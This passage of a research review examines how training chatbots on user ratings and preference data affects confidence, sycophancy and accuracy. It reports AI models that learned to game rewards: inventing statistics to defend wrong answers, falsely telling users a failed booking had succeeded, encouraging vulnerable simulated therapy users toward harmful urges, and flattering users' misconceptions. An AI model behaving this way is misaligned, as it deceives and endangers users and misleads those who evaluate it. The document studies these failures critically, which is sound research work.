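The reasons users give for their ratings also suggest that accuracy is only one concern. Users of Scholar QA left 383 neutral or negative comments. The most common request was for more detail, even though the average answer ran to about 2,400 words, and incorrect or missing references came second. *SEAM* (2026) describes a small trial of a system that finds and connects posts from a local community, in which 12 people left 27 ratings. Participants gave relevant memories as a reason for eight of the 23 positive ratings, and a correct answer for only two.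 They did care about mistakes, but they dealt with them in writing. About a quarter of their 155 follow-up messages corrected the system or added to the original post.

### What users write instead

Users' written replies can show what a thumbs rating leaves out, but they are also noisy. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) sorts them into praise and four kinds of negative feedback, such as rephrasing the request or pointing out an error. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied these categories to two large collections of chatbot conversations. In the 109 conversations they labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. By contrast, positive thumbs ratings usually outnumber negative ones. Satisfied users have less reason to write back than users who want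 a better answer.

Praise did not always mean the answer was good. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users often praised the chatbot for going along with improper requests. Refusals were about as common before praise as before criticism, and made up less than 3% of answers in every group. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, refusals usually lost the vote. The larger comparisons of praise and criticism relied on a language model to detect feedback. Its labels for praise, criticism and neutral messages matched the hand labels only 55% of the time, so the comparisons could easily have missed small differences.

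Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that written feedback is valuable. They had two models revise answers that real users had criticized, with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. However, a language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence was stronger in a test with deliberately planted errors, where kappa was 0.81 and the criticism raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%.

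Before the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove criticism that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model kept 48% of the criticism as relevant to anyone who might ask the same question. A company can't filter thumbs-down ratings this way unless the user adds a comment or explains the problem in the conversation. Without an explanation, the reward model gets the same label from a user who wanted a vegan recipe and a user who spotted an error the chat model had stated confidently.

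## Laboratory experiments that train models on human approval

Researchers have tested whether reward models learn to prefer confident answers by scoring the same answer with different wording, and whether training passes that preference on by comparing models before and after training. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer work has repeated parts of them on later models. These experiments use paid annotators, voters on a public website or simulated users, not production ratings.

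### GPT-4's answer probabilities

Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are the classic evidence that post-training can harm calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. It then grouped the answers by probability and checked how often those in each group were right. Before post-training, the expected calibration error was 0.007, so the probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, it was 0.074, or more than seven points.

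The plots cover only GPT-4's internal probabilities. They don't show whether it hedged less or stated higher percentages after post-training, and internal and stated confidence can change in opposite directions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes a 2023 finding that models' internal probabilities became less well calibrated after RLHF, while the percentages they wrote became better calibrated.

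The plots also can't show that human feedback was the cause. OpenAI compared the model only at the start and end of post-training, so fine-tuning on example answers could also have caused the change. Even if reinforcement learning was the cause, it could have worsened calibration without raters preferring a confident tone. Suppose the model gives option B a probability of 70%, and such answers are right 70% of the time. A reward model that can't identify the exceptions scores B just 0.1 higher than the alternatives, because B is usually right. With a KL penalty of b = 0.05, the earlier formula multiplies the odds of B by 7.4 and raises its probability to about 95%, although such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

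A later comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined three versions of the small open model Mistral 7B: the original, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training loss. Text prediction and fine-tuning on example answers use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and DPO does not. This explanation would apply no matter who chose the preferred answers.

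Newer models have the same problem. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured a calibration error of 21% for GPT-4o and 25% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning and DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found an error of about 20% for another DPO-trained Llama. These figures are for finished models, so they don't show which stage of training caused the problem.

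### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor high stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). A well-calibrated reward model would favor high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones, but the models they tested consistently favored high scores on both. When the rejected answer had a high score and the preferred answer a low one, the models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without the scores.

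Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar bias in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a newer version of that test. They compared answers beginning "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones can reasonably score a plain right answer above a hedged one, but it should score a hedged wrong answer above a plain one. All five models scored the plain wrong answer higher. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%. The penalty for expressing doubt that Zhou and colleagues found in an early reward model therefore persists in much newer ones.

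Fein and colleagues also repeated Leng's test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high". They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether that model had picked the right answer. The correlations ranged from close to zero to 0.35, so the reward models' preferences for confidence were only weakly related to accuracy. They did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

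### From the reward model to the chatbot

Leng and colleagues trained chatbots, but first they compared released models before and after preference training, asking each to rate its confidence in its answers to commonsense questions from 0 to 10. The models used a wider range of scores before preference training and mostly gave scores near the top afterward.

They then trained their own versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In standard training, the prompts didn't ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a number. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model also scored that number. The last two versions included corrections for the reward model's bias. The table averages the published results over six sets of questions, for models that answered without first writing out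 their reasoning.

| Version | Llama: calibration error | Llama: accuracy | Mistral: calibration error | Mistral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before PPO | 0.43 | 51.5% | 0.40 | 55.2% |
| standard PPO | 0.41 | 54.1% | 0.40 | 55.7% |
| PPO with confidence questions | 0.46 | 53.8% | 0.41 | 55.4% |
| corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.37 | 54.4% | 0.33 | 55.7% |
| corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 0.33 | 53.6% | 0.35 | 55.1% |

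Leng and colleagues report that standard PPO made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. For Llama, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, including those where the model reasoned before answering. For Mistral's direct answers, it rose in five of six comparisons, but by less than 0.02 each time.

A model's average calibration error can fall even if the model becomes more confident, as long as accuracy rises more than confidence does. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, standard PPO raised Llama's average confidence from 94% to 95% and its accuracy from 51.5% to 54.1%. Llama was already so confident before reinforcement learning that its confidence had little room to rise.

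Training with confidence questions is a better test of whether the reward model's bias reaches the chatbot, because the reward model scores the stated number. After this training, Llama's estimated average confidence rose to nearly 100%, although it still got almost half the questions wrong. Mistral's rose to between 96% and 97%. The effect of a biased reward model may therefore depend heavily on whether the answers in training express confidence. Ordinary chats seldom state confidence as a number, but they do include hedges, which Leng did not measure in the training runs.

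### Leng's two corrections

PPO-M retrains the reward model before it trains the chatbot. Each answer appears once with a random high number and once with a random low one. The loss teaches the reward model to favor the high number on the answer annotators preferred and the low number on the one they rejected:

Loss = −log σ( r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

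PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training software uses its score. The software removes the stated confidence c, scores the remaining answer, and compares that score r with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The reward is then:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the chatbot stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer 1 point below average, the effects are reversed.

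Both corrections reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. On the commonsense questions, for example, PPO-C cut Llama's error from 0.17 to 0.05 and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.0%. Llama's score for general conversation was 8.00 out of 10 with standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, so the corrected models were about as useful in ordinary chats.

The improvement came mainly from lower confidence overall, not from confidence that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues measured the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the direct-answer tests, this chance averaged between 0.51 and 0.56 in every version, with or without a correction.

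The formula for PPO-C helps explain this. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence c, so unlike a proper scoring rule, it gives the highest reward for stating 0% when the expected score is below average and 100% when it is above average. Both corrections also count an answer as good if people or the reward model prefer it. If raters miss a convincing error, the correction rewards the chatbot for stating it with high confidence.

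### Overconfidence without human raters

Training can make a model overconfident even when nobody rates its answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models under several reward rules. The models became most overconfident under the rule that rewarded only correctness, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

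A 2026 study by Xie and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), it found that fine-tuning on examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while several methods of reward optimization produce overconfidence because models exploit the reward. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong. That result comes from one unusual task and doesn't show what caused the miscalibration.

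*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a small group of components inside the models it studied raises stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Changing only ten of these components improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen this tendency, but its experiments examined models that had already gone through post-training. Together, these studies make it risky to blame human ratings for overconfidence in any chatbot that also went through other kinds of reinforcement learning.

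### Agreeing with false beliefs

Sycophancy experiments test whether a false answer can win more approval than a true one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training at Anthropic to score three kinds of answer: convincing ones that agreed with the user, ones that only said the user was wrong, and ones that also explained why. That reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

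The reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure reflects the difference in detail as much as the difference in truth, since a correction without an explanation gives the user very little. The 45% figure is more worrying because both answers gave reasons.

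Similarly, crowdworkers usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The workers had no internet access and didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. A user who does might be even more inclined to approve of an answer that confirms their belief.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately made this test hard. For each sycophantic answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, so the answers were more persuasive than ordinary chatbot answers would usually be.

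Using Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers that an ordinary model wrote to each prompt, a method called best-of-N sampling, reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The model became less likely to change its answer to suit the user's beliefs or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning with the same reward model, repeating such mistakes became more common, as did tailoring feedback to whether the user liked a text.

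In a further test, the team told a model to be sycophantic and used best-of-N sampling to find its most truthful answers. With 4,096 answers to choose from, the reward model still selected a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth. The reward model made the answers more truthful on average, but there were many truthful answers it did not select.

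Newer reward models still have this weakness. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on questions where the model had ranked the right answer first, this time adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### When sycophancy appears in training

Flaws in reward models don't prove that preference training causes most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three open model families (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), which gave nine comparisons. The developers of each family had released a copy of the model from each stage of training.

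Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high before preference training as after it. One test measured how often a model abandoned a right answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. Preference training raised this rate from 60.5% to 63.8% for OLMo, but lowered it from 50.9% to 45.1% for Tülu and from 53.4% to 48.0% for SmolLM3. OLMo's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came later, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

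These results fit Sharma's observation that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also weakens the case against human preferences. It found that preferred answers validated users only somewhat more than rejected ones, and that the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

Preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Much of the fine-tuning data in Yang's three families came from leading commercial models that had undergone preference training, so those examples could have passed on sycophancy learned from human approval. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three families. All three models are small, and none of the tests measured stated confidence. The study is good evidence against treating preference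 training as the main source of sycophancy in every model, but it provides little evidence about whether such training removes hedges.

### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and accuracy in the same experiment. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar answers. They rewarded programs only for passing two simple tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

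The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted as right |
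|---|---|---|---|
| reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model became better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong choice consistently. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried.

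The theory assumed that d, the share of errors people notice, was fixed, but training lowered it in Wen's experiment. It fell from 53% to 30% with the Chatbot Arena reward, from 59% to 35% with the other reading reward, and from 70% to 52% in programming. In both reading tests, d dropped below the 40% needed to make abstaining the better choice in the theory's main example. If a company then collected new ratings on such a model's answers, those ratings would favor abstaining even less.

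Several checks support the result. Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, and 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the models were trained. When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

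The reading task required the model to choose one of two options, so it couldn't abstain. Wen and colleagues also measured the readers' confidence rather than the model's. After the model was trained, readers more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. A chatbot can have this effect by giving better-sounding reasons, without hedging less or stating a higher confidence percentage.

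### Simulated thumbs ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same form of ratings that chat products collect. Language models played the users and gave the ratings. The team used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from individual responses labeled good or bad, instead of pairs of responses. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training several times.

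The experiment most relevant to overconfidence involved a booking assistant. When a booking failed, the simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded. This matches the theory's case in which users don't notice an error before they rate the response.

In another experiment, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most users rated responsible advice highly, but some were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to identify gameable users from clues in their backgrounds and encourage them to give in, even when they made up just 2% of users. It continued to behave appropriately with everyone else.

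Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored no differently than it had before training. A calibration test could miss a similar problem. If a chatbot overstated its confidence by 30 percentage points to 2% of users and was perfectly calibrated with the rest, its average overconfidence would be only 0.6 points. Researchers would have to test the chatbot with different kinds of users to find the problem.

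Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some experiments. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiments show what training can do if users rate in a certain way, but the researchers chose how the simulated users would behave. The team acknowledges that some of the settings were unrealistic. The results can't show how many real users reward false assurances, or whether a company's other rewards would outweigh their ratings.

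### Comparing the designs

| Study | Source of approval | Real or simulated raters | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report | all of post-training combined | mixed with other training | calibration of internal probabilities |
| Leng and colleagues | reward models built from preference data | existing data, no new raters | calibration of stated confidence, accuracy |
| Fein and colleagues | existing reward models | no new raters | scores for hedges, confidence and agreement, with no chatbot trained |
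| Sharma and colleagues (2023) | annotator preferences and AI judgments | real and AI | sycophancy, truthfulness |
| Yang and colleagues | preference data for three open models | existing data, no new raters | sycophancy at each stage |
| Wen and colleagues | public votes, human judgments, simple tests | real, except in the programming reward | accuracy, persuasion |
| Williams and colleagues | thumbs ratings | simulated | deception, manipulation, sycophancy |

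Together, these experiments give good evidence that reward models penalize hedges and that training on flawed approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The evidence that such training also raises stated confidence is weaker and depends mostly on Leng's runs with confidence questions.

None of the experiments trains a chatbot on thumbs ratings from real users and measures its calibration before and after. They also don't test how often a trained chatbot drops a hedge or abstention in ordinary conversation, or what happens when most users leave no rating. To isolate the effect of the ratings, an experiment would need a control group trained the same way on ratings unrelated to confidence, because reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence by itself.

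## Meta's live tests of training on user reactions

Meta has published the two most detailed accounts of a company training live chatbots on its users' reactions. Han and colleagues rewarded the general Meta AI assistant for answers likely to receive a heart, then tested the result on the public. Nie and colleagues tried several kinds of reaction for Meta's character chatbots and decided against using them directly as a reward. Neither team measured a chatbot's calibration, and the characters exist mainly for entertainment and companionship, so many of their replies have no right answer. The papers show what a reward model learns from reactions and how a chatbot's behavior then changes, but whether those changes include unwarranted confidence can only be inferred.

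### Why hearts and not thumbs

Meta AI users leave a heart by holding a finger on a message and choosing the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link, they compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for how many prompts each user sent on the first day and how often the user generated images.

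A ten-point rise in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are small. If half of all users stay, 8% higher odds correspond to a 51.9% chance of staying, and 5% higher odds to a 51.2% chance.

People who already like a product may both react to it and come back, so the result doesn't show that getting more hearts would keep more users. The team reports hearts but not retention for the versions it later tested. Retention is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a user who never discovers a mistake has no reason to leave.

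Han and colleagues have a stronger argument for using reactions at all, which is that users know what they wanted from a conversation, while paid annotators follow guidelines somebody else wrote. This argument is convincing for a request for comfort or a birthday message, where the user is the best judge of whether the reply worked.

### What the heart model could predict

The reward model predicted hearts well. In 5,000 later conversations, it scored a message with a heart above one without 85% of the time. The two messages usually answer different prompts, so some of that success may come from recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts.

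A second test is more relevant to how companies choose between models. The team had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared their average scores from the heart model with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. But none of those versions had been trained on the heart model's score, so the test doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a chatbot is trained to raise it. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it mainly measures positive tone.

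Two weaknesses of the heart model matter most for calibration. First, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The paper gives no figure for this, but it reports that users tended to leave hearts on encouraging messages, friendly endings, and factual answers they believed were correct. Some users were therefore trying to reward accuracy, but the reward model couldn't reliably identify the accurate answers, so it had little basis for penalizing confident errors.

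The team concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Training on it could still affect how confident answers sound, because hedging is partly a matter of style. "It opened in 1871!" is both more cheerful and more certain than "I think it was the early 1870s", so a reward for cheerfulness could easily favor certainty too. The team didn't test how the model scored hedges.

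Second, the heart model sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. The team tried filtering these examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. It then left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward model to protect refusals. That model was trained on prompts with harmful intent, so there is no obvious reason it would also protect an answer like "I don't know when the line opened", which is harmless and just as unlikely to win a heart. The paper doesn't discuss abstentions separately from refusals.

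Han and colleagues also say that the heart model was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its predicted chance of a heart roughly matched how often users left one. This calibration doesn't measure whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy.

### A test of single ratings

The team also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single ratings instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired answers from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labeled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' choices than one trained on the full pairs.

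This result is encouraging for companies that have only thumbs or hearts, but the test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that real reactions depend on the kind of prompt. The team chose which answer to keep at random, so every prompt had an even chance of a 1 or a 0, whatever its topic. Real hearts cluster around companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In the invented example from the first section, hedged answers got fewer thumbs-up only because they were more common on hard questions, where users gave fewer thumbs-up. Random selection removes such patterns, so the test can't show how much they would distort a reward model trained on real reactions.

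### The live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot from Llama 3 70B. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts. The team then randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
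| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row of results comes from live users, while the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts. Hearts stayed rare even in the aggressive version, at about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate version. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but some users send many prompts and leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain could be chance.

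The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points lower than the baseline, which gives the baseline's answer a 56% chance of winning a comparison between the two, a real but modest loss.

Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The heart model alone scored answers to prompts in the heart set, so a cheerful mistake there could not lose reward for being unhelpful. The other two reward models could discourage such mistakes only indirectly, through what the chatbot learned on their prompts. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest giving the heart reward only to answers with high helpfulness scores. That would stop needless farewells, but it would discourage confident errors only if the helpfulness model could detect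 them.

### Farewells and fewer questions

Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length hardly changed (down 2% in the aggressive version), so the general preference for longer answers can't explain the extra hearts.

The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye in every reply. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a chat. The reward model seems to have treated goodbyes as something users liked.

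Extra farewells can explain only a little of the gain in hearts. About 2% more of the messages contained "bye", and if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, hearts would rise by about 2%, compared with the 28% the team observed. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on hearts can therefore make a common behavior less frequent, even at the lower of the two weights. The team counted closing offers such as "How can I help you further?" as follow-up questions, so the drop isn't evidence that the chatbot stopped asking users what they meant.

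The farewells are the best evidence in either paper that a quirk in users' reactions can carry over into the trained chatbot's behavior. Users left more hearts on messages that said goodbye, the heart model gave farewells high scores, and the trained chatbot said goodbye more often. Nobody has traced hedging in the same way, but if hedged answers receive fewer hearts than plain ones, this test gives good reason to expect training to make hedged answers rarer.

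### Clarifying questions

Nie and colleagues found a bias in their thumbs models that is more closely related to calibration. As the first section described, users tend to give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows a clarifying question, not to the question itself. A chatbot asks such a question to show that it is unsure what the user wants, so training with a reward model that scores these questions low encourages it to guess.

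Suppose, for example, that a user asks when the railway to Newcastle opened, and is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Australia. Suppose also that users give a thumbs-up to 4% of answers about the right city, none about the wrong one, and 0.5% of replies that ask which city they meant.

| | Thumbs-up for the first reply | Thumbs-up over both replies |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the city | 2% | 2% |
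| Ask, then answer | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Asking is better for the user and earns more approval over the conversation, but a reward model that scores one reply at a time would favor guessing. The table ignores users who correct a wrong guess and then like the next answer, which would narrow the gap. The reinforcement learning that Nie and colleagues used also optimizes only the next message in a fixed conversation, so a later thumbs-up can't increase the reward for the question that led to it.

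Their other useful signal was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. A question invites a reply, so this signal might partly offset the bias, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. The signal is also flawed because people sometimes write back to complain about a bad answer.

The other three biases (toward the ends of conversations, toward types of request that attract thumbs, and toward conversations that were already going well) don't directly concern uncertainty. The bias toward the ends of conversations also produced the farewells in Han's test, which suggests that it isn't limited to one product.

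### Ranking answers instead of rewarding them

Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues used their thumbs-up and continuation models only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. Ranking has a milder effect than reinforcement learning because it can only pick from replies that existing models already write. Reinforcement learning can keep pushing a chatbot toward whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any the reward model learned from. But ranking can still pass on a reward model's preferences. If the thumbs model always scored direct answers above clarifying questions, the fine-tuning examples would contain fewer questions than the candidates did. Han's training also picked the best of four answers, over roughly 10,000 steps, and it still produced the farewells. Much of the protection must therefore come from using ranking sparingly and alongside other scores.

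Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot app, had tried a similar idea earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on users' behavior and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them, without changing the chat model. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. According to Chai Research, its users produced 14 million requests to retry a reply each day, but only 700,000 star ratings. Users retry when they want a different reply, so retries are a plentiful source of negative feedback, though the rejected reply may have been dull rather than wrong.

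Nie and colleagues offer some evidence that reactions track quality. In a small study, the thumbs-up and continuation models broadly agreed with the main preference model about which versions were better, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 failed with users, which the rising scores don't seem to have predicted.

### Why version 12 failed

Before each release, the team measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies over the previous version's on two sets of prompts, one from real users and one from internal testers. After release, week-long A/B tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it.

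| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts of any release, yet people used it slightly less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the reward model, meaning that the chatbot had learned to get higher scores from the model in ways that didn't please people.

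This reward model was trained on annotators' choices between two replies, not on thumbs ratings. Version 12 is therefore not direct evidence against production ratings, although the team cites it as a reason to keep them out of reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't say whether user-signal models also contributed to that version's reward. The episode does show that training on annotator preferences can also lead to overfitting, even though the team could filter and control those preferences much more closely than thumbs ratings.

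One reason may be that reward models go out of date quickly. A preference model trained on data up to October 18, 2024 correctly predicted only 51% of annotators' choices in November's batch of live chats, which is about chance. A reward model trained on old ratings might similarly score a newer chatbot's wording inaccurately, including its hedges.

After version 12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%. The evidence for this rule is weak, since version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version, and version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Neither rule is reliable, though, because there was only one clear failure.

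### Style and knowledge

Removing a bias from a reward model may not remove it from the chatbot. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the scores. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the increase to the chatbot imitating earlier messages in each conversation, which were full of emojis. The test doesn't rule out another explanation, that emojis accompany a chatty style the reward model scored highly for other reasons. Under either explanation, hiding hedges from the reward model may not be enough to preserve them in the chatbot's replies.

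The character chatbots kept most of their general knowledge, and training for engagement didn't make later versions less accurate on the MMLU exam questions. The Llama model that the team started from scored 83.6%, version 7 scored 79.5%, and version 14 scored 84.5%. The team reported only accuracy, though it could also have checked calibration on these questions by recording the probability of each answer, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

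### Assistants and coding tools elsewhere

Other companies have trained on live feedback too. *DMA* (2025) describes a trial of several months on an assistant at a large telecommunications and cloud provider. The system updated itself whenever it collected about 500 new pieces of reliable feedback. Without feedback on whole responses, the share of satisfied sessions was 68.7%, nearly nine points lower than with the full system. A language model judged satisfaction by reading the session, so the trial shows that feedback made conversations look more successful but doesn't show that it made the answers more accurate.

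Coding tools have a better source of feedback than thumbs ratings, because programmers keep, change or delete what the tool writes. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud left in place after editing. The share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The finished code shows the model what it should have written, which a thumbs-down can't do. The paper goes too far in treating that code as "irrefutable ground truth", since developers also leave bugs in their code.

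A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, optimizing its Copilot tool for acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

### When silence pays

The code editor Cursor provides the clearest example of user feedback training a model to hold back. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

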